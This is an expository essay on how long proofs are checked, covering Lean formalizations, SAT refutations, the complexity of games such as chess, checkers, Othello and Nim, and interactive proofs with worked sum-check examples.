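A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks that each inference follows from the axioms and from the definitions and theorems it has already accepted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that people skip steps they find obvious, but Lean needs all of them. Lean also starts from the small part of mathematics that somebody has already formalized.

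That is why formal proofs of old theorems can be so long. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the software that coordinated Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, reports that the work took 11 days and that the proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

A gap or an extra axiom can undermine a proof that passes Lean's check. An author marks a gap with the keyword "sorry", and Lean accepts it provisionally. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the Fermat proof has no such gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

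*p_ne_np* is a Lean package described as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, with "0 sorries, 2 axioms". Having no sorries, or gaps in the proof, is a good sign, but the result still depends on the two axioms, which could assume the hard part. Another author has posted a Lean development whose final theorem is that P = NP. At least one of the two must rely on a false assumption or prove something other than what its title states.

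The formal statement needs the same scrutiny. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or machines mistranslating a theorem into Lean, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one they had in mind. This mistake is easy to make. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what it meant there. A statement may also include an assumption that nothing can satisfy, from which any conclusion follows. The kernel would accept the proof in each case because it has no access to the author's intent.

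For the same reason, *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, relies on careful human review of each statement.

The Pythagorean proof has a similar weak point in the program that wrote the formula. If the program had left out a triple, the refutation would still be sound, since adding the missing clauses can't create a solution. But if it had wrongly included 3, 4 and 6, the 200-terabyte proof might have refuted a formula stricter than the real question.

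Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, a reader has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post. The reader also has to understand the definitions behind each statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, these are little more than addition and powers. For VP ≠ VNP, they include circuits, their size and families of polynomials, and a careless definition of any of these could make the formal statement much easier to prove than the intended theorem.

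A mismatch between the Lean proof and the written proof matters less. Gasarch cites Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who object that a Lean formalization does not correspond to the natural-language proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the two proofs differ. But then Lean has not checked the argument in the paper, which is the one people will read. Aaronson has little patience with critics who treat such deviations as refutations, and considers Lean certification stricter than what journals normally require.

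### Too many steps, and too little insight

Resolution is about as well suited to a local grader as reasoning can be, because each step is either valid or invalid and the grader can tell which by looking at only three clauses. But at one second per line, even a perfect grader would take more than 30,000 years to check a refutation with a trillion lines.

A grader must check every line of a refutation, because one bad line is enough to prove a falsehood. The original six clauses have solutions, and lines 9 to 11 correctly derive a from them. A dishonest prover can add ¬a without justification as the next line and derive the empty clause on the line after that. If a trillion-line refutation contains a single bad line, a grader who checks a million lines at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

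Software can check long DRAT and Lean proofs by reading every step. Reasoning in ordinary language has no such checker, so its graders need arguments that are short as well as correct at each step. The pigeonhole principle is an encouraging case, because the right abbreviation shortens its proof from exponential to polynomial length. Abbreviations also change the grader's job, because each one is harmless in itself but the grader must understand the proof's overall plan to see why it is there.

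Someone who has checked every step of a proof may still not understand why it works. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he had confirmed each line of the proof. His adviser, Michael Sipser, then asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow (2026) recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs*. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. Noam Nisan once told him that badly written proofs can lead to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details. That is plausible for a manuscript but hardly for a 200-terabyte proof, which is too long for a person to work through.

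Mathematicians raised the same complaint about OpenAI's releases. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how programmers understand code might help, since a Lean proof can be viewed as a program. The comparison seems apt because a programmer can follow every instruction in a program and still not know what the program is for. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening versions of the AI proofs eventually, though not quickly.

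Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, refutations from solvers are "a giant heap of random information". They conjecture that a threshold like 7,825 also exists for three groups, four groups and so on. Someone trying to prove this might get some ideas from understanding why two groups fail at 7,825, but not from just approving every line of the refutation.

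## Proving that a game position is won

A chess player who claims that White wins from some position can show ten moves that end in checkmate. This line proves only that White wins if Black plays those particular replies. The full claim covers every reply Black could make at every turn, so it alternates between "there is a move for White" and "for all replies by Black".

### A game with three variables

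A *quantified Boolean formula* is a logical formula with "there is" or "for all" in front for each variable. Here is one with three variables, in which ∧ means "and":

∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)

We can treat the formula as a game between two players, Eve and Adam. Eve sets the variables marked ∃ and wants every clause to be true. Adam sets the variables marked ∀ and wants at least one clause to be false. They set the variables from left to right, and each sees the earlier choices. The formula is true exactly when Eve has a *winning strategy*, a rule for choosing each of her moves, based on the earlier choices, that wins however Adam plays.

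The last two clauses require y and z to differ, and the first requires x or y to be true. That leaves four cases to consider.

| Eve's x | Adam's y | Eve's best z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | Eve |
| true | false | true | Eve |
| false | true | false | Eve |
| false | false | either | Adam |

Eve wins by setting x to true and then making z the opposite of y. In the third row, she makes a losing move by setting x to false, but still wins because Adam fails to exploit it. A grader who saw only that game would have no reason to object to her first move.

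The order of the variables matters too. If Eve has to choose z before Adam chooses y, he can copy her choice and win. The same clauses still have three satisfying assignments, but Eve no longer has a winning strategy.

### Why every PSPACE problem is a game

Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. It belongs to PSPACE, as does deciding who wins any game of polynomially many moves. Why every other PSPACE problem translates into it is less obvious, because a program with polynomial memory can run for exponentially long, while the game corresponding to the formula lasts only one turn per variable.

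Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* illustrates the idea with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger ring on a smaller one. A stack of 64 rings takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but a program can solve the puzzle while storing little more than the positions of the rings.

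Suppose Eve claims that the program ends with the whole stack on the third peg, and Adam doubts it. Eve can't write out all the moves, but she can describe the arrangement halfway through, when 63 rings are on the middle peg and the largest is about to move. Adam then picks the half he doubts, and Eve describes the arrangement halfway through that half. After 64 rounds only one move is left, and anyone can check it.

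If Eve's claim is true, she wins by describing each arrangement correctly. If it is false, at least one half of it must be false at every stage, so Adam wins by always picking a false half.

The same game works for any program with polynomial memory. Eve can describe the memory's contents in polynomially many bits, and since the program runs for at most exponentially many steps, halving the run polynomially many times is enough. Her descriptions become variables marked ∃, Adam's choices become variables marked ∀, and the final check becomes the clauses. A single play is short, but it convinces an onlooker only if Adam is good at finding the false half. Debate between two AI systems over a line of chess has the same weakness.

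Many board games are PSPACE-complete as well, including Hex and Othello on boards of any size. *Generalized Geography* is based on a children's game in which players take turns naming cities. Each name has to begin with the last letter of the one before, nobody may repeat a city, and a player who gets stuck loses. Suppose the only cities are Seoul, London, Lima and Naples, and Eve has to follow Seoul. If she says London, Adam says Naples and she loses, because Seoul is already taken. If she says Lima, Adam is stuck and she wins.

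The generalized version replaces the cities with points and the spelling rule with arbitrary arrows between the points. David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser showed how to build any quantified formula out of such arrows. The path first passes a series of forks, where the players set the variables by going left or right. Adam then moves to a clause he thinks is false, and Eve moves to one of its entries. From there the only arrow leads back to a point at the matching fork. If the entry is true, the path has already used that point and Adam is stuck. Otherwise, Adam can move there, and Eve is stuck.

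### How large a winning strategy is

To write down a winning strategy, a prover has to include an answer to every reply the opponent could make. If both players always have 30 legal moves and each makes five moves, the strategy has to cover 30^5, or about 24 million, lines of play.

| What the prover writes down | Lines of ten moves |
|---|---|
| One game | 1 |
| A winning strategy for White | 30⁵ = 24,300,000 |
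| The smallest tree that proves an exact value | 2 × 30⁵ − 1 = 48,599,999 |
| The full game tree | 30¹⁰, about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ |

At one line per second, a checker would need about nine months to check White's strategy and 19 million years to check the full tree. The strategy is smaller because it includes only one White move in each position, although it must include all of Black's moves. This halves the exponent, but the size still grows exponentially with the length of the game. With 40 moves by each side, a strategy covers about 10⁵⁹ lines.

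The third row comes from Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*. If every position has w moves and the game lasts d moves in total, any search that establishes the exact value has to reach at least

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. The Chess Programming Wiki credits Michael Levin with the same formula in 1961. It has two large terms because an exact value needs two strategies, one that guarantees White at least that value and one that stops White from getting more. They have one line in common, the game in which both players follow their strategies. A win needs only White's strategy, since no result is better for White, but a draw needs both.

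Chess programs get close to this minimum with *alpha-beta search*, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it is no better than a move already examined. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions where one good reply was enough to stop the search, the first reply they tried was usually good enough. In positions they had searched deeply, this happened more than 90% of the time.

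Counting lines somewhat exaggerates the size of a proof, because different move orders often lead to the same position, which the prover has to deal with only once. Plaat and colleagues found that merging such repeats made the smallest tree about 4 times smaller for chess at a depth of 9 moves (counting both players' moves) and 9 times smaller for checkers at a depth of 15. They could not find the smallest proof of all, because a choice that saves work in one part of the tree may add more in another.

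### What a perfect grader or a short certificate would imply

There is strong evidence that no kind of proof can always avoid listing all these replies. The evidence comes from two short arguments, one about graders and one about certificates.

Suppose a local grader could take any position and any legal move, and decide in polynomial time whether the player who makes that move then has a winning strategy. To find out whether White wins, we could run the grader on each of White's legal moves. White wins exactly when the grader accepts at least one. There are only polynomially many moves, so this solves the game in polynomial time. If the game is PSPACE-complete, it follows that P = PSPACE.

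A less capable grader would be enough in a game without draws. Suppose its judgments are reliable only when the player to move has a win, and that it then approves exactly the moves that keep the win. We can let it choose the moves for both sides, and play any legal move when it approves none. Whoever has a winning position at the start keeps it at every turn and wins the game, so a single line of play settles who had the win. If games have polynomial length, this procedure takes polynomial time, so again P = PSPACE.

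Suppose every won position has a short certificate and no other position has one. Then "White wins" is an NP question by definition. We could translate any question in PSPACE into a position and use the position's certificate to confirm the answer, so PSPACE would be contained in NP. Since NP is contained in PSPACE, the two classes would be equal.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ PSPACE or NP ≠ PSPACE, but almost all complexity theorists believe both. Both arguments concern a method that works for *every* position. A mate in one has a very short certificate, and a much deeper win may have one too if someone finds the right idea.

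Even a compact winning strategy may not serve as a certificate, because the verifier must still confirm that it beats every sequence of replies. Suppose that for every won position there were a small circuit that chose White's moves and always won, like a perfect version of the chess networks that play well without search. A position would then be won exactly when "there is a small circuit such that, for all replies, White wins." This is a Σ₂P claim, so PSPACE would equal Σ₂P, which most researchers also consider very unlikely.

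### Chess on larger boards

Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so it is a finite problem and complexity classes do not apply to it directly. Theorists instead study chess on an n × n board, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win in this game is EXPTIME-complete.

*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines their proof, which starts from another formula game. The players take turns changing the values of variables, and each player has a formula that makes them lose if it is true after their move. Unlike Eve and Adam, who set each variable only once, these players can change their variables back and forth, so a game can take exponentially many moves. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built the formulas out of chess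 pieces. The positions of certain queens represent the variables, and when Black's losing formula is true, a white queen can escape its enclosure and go on to checkmate Black.

No polynomial-time grader can judge every move in n × n chess correctly, because P ≠ EXPTIME. This is a theorem, whereas the argument about PSPACE-complete games needs an unproved assumption. But it rules out only graders that are right about every position. Playing both sides fails here because the game might last exponentially long. The grader might even cycle through the same positions, since a move can keep a win without making progress toward mate.

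If every won position in n × n chess had a short certificate, NP would equal EXPTIME. Almost nobody believes the two are equal, but this has not been disproved, so short certificates have not been ruled out.

A polynomial-time verifier might not have time to read the record of even one game. *Chess God's number grows exponentially* (2014) shows that the number of moves needed to get from one position to another can grow exponentially with the size of the board, even if both players cooperate.

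Bläser and Czerner (2026) explain in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that the complexity of chess depends on its rule for ending long games. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If n × n chess has a similar rule with a polynomial limit, games have polynomial length and deciding whether a position is won is PSPACE-complete. Without such a rule, the usual argument for membership in PSPACE fails, because polynomial memory may not be enough to store the current line of play. If the problem were in PSPACE even without the rule, PSPACE would equal EXPTIME.

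Banning repeated positions forces every chess game to end, but it makes chess harder still. J. M. Robson proved that chess with this ban is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The ban adds difficulty because the legal moves depend on every earlier position, so a novice with a rulebook could no longer confirm that a move is legal just by looking at the board.

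Go under Chinese rules has the same ban, and its complexity has been open for more than 40 years. Bläser and Czerner proved that deciding who wins is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes a circuit that recognizes every earlier position. They left the case without the circuit open.

These are all worst-case results, and the worst cases can look very odd. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein remarked that players "would have a hard time" reaching their positions from a reasonable start. The theorem is therefore only indirect evidence about ordinary chess. Much of the direct evidence comes from endgames that computers have solved completely.

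### Wins more than 500 moves long

An *endgame tablebase* contains the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. Ken Thompson did much of the pioneering work. *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) describes how a program builds a tablebase by working backward from checkmate. The program first marks every position in which White can give mate in one move. Next it marks the positions in which every Black move leads to a marked position, then those in which White has at least one move to a marked position, and so on until it finds nothing new. On an n × n board, this kind of calculation takes exponential time, which shows that chess generalized to such boards is in EXPTIME.

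The tables for up to five pieces, including the kings, take up about 7 gigabytes, and those for six pieces take up 1.2 terabytes. The seven-piece tables that researchers in Moscow computed take up 140 terabytes, according to Regan. The sixth and seventh pieces each multiplied the storage by more than 100, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

Some wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. In one seven-piece position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture and then a few more to give mate. The program marked this position in its 1,034th round, after months of computation. In a tournament, this win would be a draw because of the 50-move rule. Regan also reports a position where mate takes 545 moves.

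Even much shorter wins can be impossible for experts to understand. Regan, an international master, considered a position that could have arisen in a 2010 world championship game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White, with two rooks and a pawn against a queen, can force mate in 99 moves, but only by starting with a quiet king move from f2 to g2. Regan called it "a move neither of us understands" and doubted that a human would find it. Later in the line, White takes three moves to return to the same position, but with Black to move. This is a familiar trick in chess, but Regan had no idea why it was necessary there.

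Grandmasters have also misjudged endings with only four pieces. Players used to believe that a rook defending against a queen had to stay close to its king. Thompson's tables showed that the rook could often move far from the king and hold out for up to 31 moves before the queen captured it. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the computer's perfect defense. Browne failed within 50 moves. After a lot of study he tried again, and captured the rook on move 50.

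A local grader can check a tablebase one entry at a time. Suppose each won position is listed with the number of turns left until mate, counting both players' turns. If it is White's turn, the grader checks that some move leads to a won position with a lower number. If it is Black's turn and Black is not already checkmated, the grader checks that Black has a legal move and that every legal move leads to a won position with a lower number. If every entry passes, all the wins are real, because the numbers cannot keep falling forever and only checkmate has the number zero.

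Without the numbers, this check could count two positions as won because of each other, while White shuffled between them forever. Regan notes that programs using smaller tables that leave out the distances may similarly go around in cycles.

A grader who trusts the table can instantly approve the king move to g2 by confirming that the distance to mate falls. Without that trust, the grader has to check a large part of the table, just as the reader of a refutation has to check every line.

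Storing only some of the entries would help, but Regan explains that a short search can't reliably find the rest if the table keeps only positions whose distance from mate is a multiple of ten turns. Black can play inferior moves that skip the stored distances, so the search may end before it reaches a stored position. The method would work for an ordinary route through a network, where no opponent can choose part of the path.

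The rules of chess fit on half a page and determine every entry in the table, so they are a very short description of it. But they are not a short certificate, because a checker who has only the rules must repeat the computation.

### Checkers and Othello

Researchers have solved two popular board games from their usual starting positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They ran the proof on dozens of computers from 1989 on, with some interruptions, and it took about 10¹⁴ calculations. The team built tables for all 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces, then searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached positions in those tables.

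In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions, is also a draw. For the proof, Takizawa used a modified version of an existing Othello program to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 of the 64 squares still empty.

Both computations examined only a tiny fraction of the positions in their game. Even if each of the 10¹⁴ calculations for checkers had dealt with a different position, they would have covered one position in 5 million. The computations could skip the rest because proving a draw requires only one good move for the defender in each position, and positions that the defender can avoid don't have to be examined. The results therefore do not give the right move in every position of checkers or Othello, whereas a tablebase gives it for every position in the endings it covers.

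The proofs are still far too large for a person to read. Someone who doubts that checkers is a draw can play a perfect program any number of times without winning, but those games show only that the program withstands the moves they tried. To confirm the result, they would have to check the tables and the search by machine or repeat the computation.

### Nim and the one-line proof

A position with a large game tree can have a short proof. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Starting from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the game can go 431,128 different ways, but a player can prove in one line that the right move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

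The proof uses the *exclusive or* of the heap sizes, written ⊕. In binary, each digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the sizes have a 1 in that place, and 0 otherwise.

| Heap | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| 3, reduced to 1 | 011 | 001 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 | 101 |
| Exclusive or | 010 | 000 |

Charles Bouton proved in 1901 that the player to move loses exactly when this result is zero, so the equation 1 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 5 = 0 justifies the move in one line. This move is also the only winning one, because making the result zero by changing another heap would mean increasing the 4 to 6 or the 5 to 7.

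Bouton's theorem has a short proof. If the result is zero, every column contains an even number of 1s. Any move changes the digits of exactly one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. If the result is not zero, the player to move can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column. Changing that 1 to 0, and flipping the heap's digit in every other odd column, makes every column even. The move is legal because the leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller.

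A player who leaves zero can therefore leave zero again after every reply. The objects eventually run out, and empty heaps also give zero, so this player takes the last object.

This argument covers all 431,128 games and every other starting position. A local grader who knows the theorem can judge any move in Nim by looking only at the heaps it leaves. Without the theorem, the grader couldn't tell from 1 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 5 = 0 who wins, and would have to explore the tree. The pigeonhole principle also makes proofs short, but only for a grader who knows it.

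Programs that learn by playing may not find it. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study of AI systems on Nim. The researchers chose Nim because they could compare every move with the correct one. They concluded that learning patterns was not enough and that more abstract representations might help.

Nim is easy because a move in one heap does not affect the others, and the players can combine the heap sizes with simple arithmetic. Nim also gives both players the same moves, but this alone does not make a game easy. Generalized Geography does the same, yet using up a point there can change which moves are available much later and in a different part of the network. In chess, too, one move can affect pieces all over the board.

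Fraenkel's *Can one perceive the alpine wind of a game?* describes a research program that adds complications to Nim one at a time to see what separates it from chess. Fraenkel (2006) had already rejected the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves, since a moderately large game of Nim has more. He also considered whether chess might have an easy strategy that everyone has missed, but thought this unlikely, mainly because n × n chess is EXPTIME-complete. That theorem rules out a fast rule like Bouton's that works on boards of every size, but the 8 × 8 game could still have a shortcut.

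## How questioning a prover can replace a long certificate

Unsatisfiable formulas and won game positions seem to have no short certificates in general, but this limits only a prover who hands over a written proof and answers no questions. A verifier who can ask the prover random questions can check far more, including who wins any game of polynomial length.

### Telling two networks apart

Suppose six people form a single ring of friendships in one network and two separate triangles in another. Everyone has two friends in both networks, but no relabeling of the people turns one network into the other. When two networks match, the relabeling is a short certificate. It is much less clear what would certify that two large networks don't match, because every relabeling has to fail.

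Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, describe how a prover can show that two networks don't match by answering questions. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks don't match, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they do match, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A prover who falsely claims that two matching networks don't match therefore answers k rounds correctly with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

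The verifier already knows the answers to its questions. It is testing whether the prover can do something that would be impossible if the claim were false.

### Completeness and soundness

An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time verifier that can use random numbers. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
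- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with small probability.

The class IP contains every decision problem whose "yes" answers have such a proof. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which an honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ on an input of n bits. The exact threshold hardly matters, since the verifier can repeat the exchange to reduce the error.

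Soundness holds against every prover, even one that knows the verifier's program and everything else except which random numbers the verifier will pick next. If the verifier used no randomness, interaction would add nothing to NP, because the prover could work out all the questions in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary certificate.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a similar idea that year. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan later found the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a verifier check the sum of exponentially many numbers. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) recounts how the protocol showed that interactive proofs were far more powerful than anyone had thought. Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP =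 PSPACE.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Suppose a prover claims that the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) has exactly four satisfying assignments. To test this claim with the sum-check protocol, the verifier first translates the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| ¬a | 1 − a |
| a ∧ b | ab |
| a ∨ b | a + b − ab |

The formula becomes the polynomial

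g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

If every input is 0 or 1, g equals 1 when the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, so adding up g over all eight assignments counts the solutions. This is easy with three variables, but with 100 the sum has 2^100 terms, too many for anyone to add one by one.

Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value when x₁ is 3. That value has no logical meaning, but inputs like 3 let the verifier ask many more questions.

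The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 17, so only remainders after division by 17 matter. For example, −4 and 13 are equal modulo 17, written −4 ≡ 13. Working modulo 17 keeps the numbers small and gives the verifier 17 possible challenges. The modulus has to be prime, and it has to be larger than the number of assignments so that two different counts can't leave the same remainder.

### Checking the claim of four solutions

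In the first round, the prover keeps x₁ as a variable X and sums g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The result is 2 + X − X². At X = 0 it gives the number of solutions with x₁ false, and at X = 1 the number with x₁ true. Both are 2, so the verifier confirms that they add up to 4.

The verifier then picks a random number, say 3, and substitutes it for X. This gives −4, so the prover is now committed to claiming that g adds up to −4 over the settings of x₂ and x₃ when x₁ = 3. The next two rounds do the same for x₂ and then x₃.

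| Round | Prover's message | Values at 0 and 1 | Random challenge | Value to defend next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | −4 ≡ 13 |
| 2 | 2Y − 3 | −3 − 1 = −4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 − 21Z | 14 − 7 = 7 | 2 | −28 ≡ 6 |

After the third round no variables are left. The prover is committed to g(3, 5, 2) = −28, and the verifier can calculate this value without help:

(3 + 5 − 15)(1 − 3 + 6) = −7 × 4 = −28 ≡ 6.

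The two values match, so the verifier accepts. It has evaluated g once instead of eight times. With n variables it still needs only one evaluation, along with n short messages.

The verifier can't skip that last evaluation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which uses sum-check in a method for proving how a language model was trained, warns that the protocol "reduces the size of a claim; it never discharges one." The verifier always needs some way to check the small claim that remains.

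### A prover who claims five

Now suppose the prover claims five solutions. The true first message would expose the lie, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2 + 2X − X². With the same challenges, the exchange could go as follows.

| Round | False message | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Value claimed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
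| 1 | 2 + 2X − X² | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 | −1 ≡ 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 5Y − 3 | −3 + 2 = −1 | 5 | 22 ≡ 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 − 6Z | 14 + 8 = 22 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Every sum comes out right, so the verifier has no reason to object during the three rounds. But each false claim forces the prover to make another, and the last is that g(3, 5, 2) = 2. The verifier calculates that the value is actually 6 and rejects.

The prover escapes only if a challenge happens to hit an input where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. The claim left over is then true, and the prover can answer honestly from there on. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d inputs, because their difference has at most d roots. The first message has degree 2, since x₁ occurs in both clauses, and the other two have degree 1. The chances of escape in the three rounds are therefore at most 2/17, 1/17 and 1/17, or 4/17 in total.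 (The verifier must also reject any message whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could choose a polynomial that agrees with the true one almost everywhere.)

A 24% chance of escape is much too high, but a larger prime reduces it. Couillard and colleagues use the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, which would lower the bound in this example to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol's security properties in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

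The order of the messages matters as much as the size of the prime. If the prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 3, it could send 6 + 11X − X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 16, which add up to 22 ≡ 5, as the false claim requires. But at X = 3 it gives 30 ≡ 13, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would accept the false claim of five solutions.

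### From counting solutions to winning games

A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its number of solutions is zero, so sum-check already gives every problem in coNP an interactive proof. PSPACE needs more, because the claim that a player wins a game alternates between "there is" and "for all". The translation replaces these phrases with arithmetic too:

- "For all y, f(y)" becomes f(0) × f(1), which is 1 only if both values are 1.
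- "There is a y such that f(y)" becomes f(0) + f(1) − f(0)f(1), which is 1 if at least one of them is.

The prover again sends a polynomial in one variable each round, and the verifier checks it against the previous claim with the matching rule.

However, these rules multiply polynomials together, which can double the degree each time. After n variables, the degree could be about 2ⁿ, and the messages would be too long to read. The protocol keeps the degree low by using the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1. After every multiplication, it replaces f(x) with (1 − x)f(0) + x f(1), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but no powers of x above the first. The verifier can't do this to a huge polynomial itself, so each replacement takes another round with a new random challenge. This adds roughly n²/2 rounds, so the total is still polynomial in n.

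The game from the previous section, ∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z), is a small example. Translating "there is a z" gives a polynomial of degree 4 in y, which the replacement simplifies to x + y − xy. "For all y" then multiplies its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which gives x × 1 = x. Eve therefore wins if she sets x to 1 and loses if she sets it to 0, which matches the table of moves. "There is an x" gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the formula is true.

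The Towers of Hanoi game also reduced a huge claim to a small one, but it depended on Adam's skill at finding the false half. If Eve lies so that only one half is false at each stage, a questioner who chooses at random has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of choosing the false half in all 64 rounds. In sum-check, the questioner can ask at random and needs no skill, because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every input.

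The other half of Shamir's theorem is that interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE. An algorithm with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation, one at a time, and calculate the best prover's chance of success. So n × n chess without a limit on moves has an interactive proof only if PSPACE = EXPTIME. (Questioning two provers who can't communicate would be enough even for that game, by a theorem of Babai, Fortnow and Lund.)

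### What the honest prover has to do

The refutation of the Boolean Pythagorean triples formula takes up 200 terabytes. In a sum-check proof that the formula has no solutions, the prover's message for each variable would be a polynomial of degree at most the number of clauses containing that variable. Even with arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2⁷⁸²⁵, all the messages and challenges would fit in about 70 megabytes, and an ordinary computer could check them in seconds.

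But the prover would have to produce those messages. In the version that *zkLLMPoT* describes, the prover keeps tables of values that halve in size each round, but its total work still grows in proportion to 2ⁿ. For this formula n is 7,825, so no computer could ever finish. Unlike Heule and colleagues' solvers, a prover that adds up every term cannot rule out many assignments at once.

Probably no protocol can spare the prover this work for every problem in PSPACE. If honest provers could always work in polynomial time, a computer could play both prover and verifier and solve the problem itself. Randomized polynomial-time algorithms would then solve every problem in PSPACE, which hardly anyone believes they can.

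The verifier also needs the question as an explicit formula or program that it can turn into a polynomial. A person may be able to say whether an essay is helpful, but that judgment isn't defined when an input is 3 rather than 0 or 1. IP = PSPACE can fail when the computation includes calls to an oracle, and a later section discusses this problem as it applies to human judgment.

### Delegating an ordinary computation

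A prover can easily carry out many useful computations that are too long for the verifier to repeat. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives a protocol for this situation. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs in nearly linear time, little longer than it takes to read the input. The subtitle calls such provers "muggles", after the people without magic in *Harry Potter*. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) calls protocols like this one "doubly efficient" because both sides are fast.

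The protocol treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers, where each layer takes its inputs from the one below. The prover first states the output. Each layer is computed from the one below, so a claim about it is equivalent to a claim about a sum over the lower layer's gates. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about the lower layer's polynomial at random points. The two parties repeat this for each layer until the remaining claim is about the original input, which the verifier has.

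The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, so it saves a lot of time only if the circuit is shallow. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes 20 layers. A computation whose million steps must happen one after another takes about a million, so checking it saves the verifier little or no work compared with running it. The prover must still evaluate every gate, and a circuit that searches a game tree may have exponentially many gates even if it has few layers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) builds on this protocol to supervise AI systems, as the section on sampled human judgments discusses.

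Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which suits sum-check very well. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications of numbers. In the protocol that *Sable* (2026) uses, the prover's extra work to prove the product correct grows only as n², so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the matrices grow. *Sable* applies this protocol to the whole computation that produces a language model's output, bit for bit. Such a proof would show that a company ran the model it said it ran, but not that the model's answer is true.

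### Certifying a solver's answer

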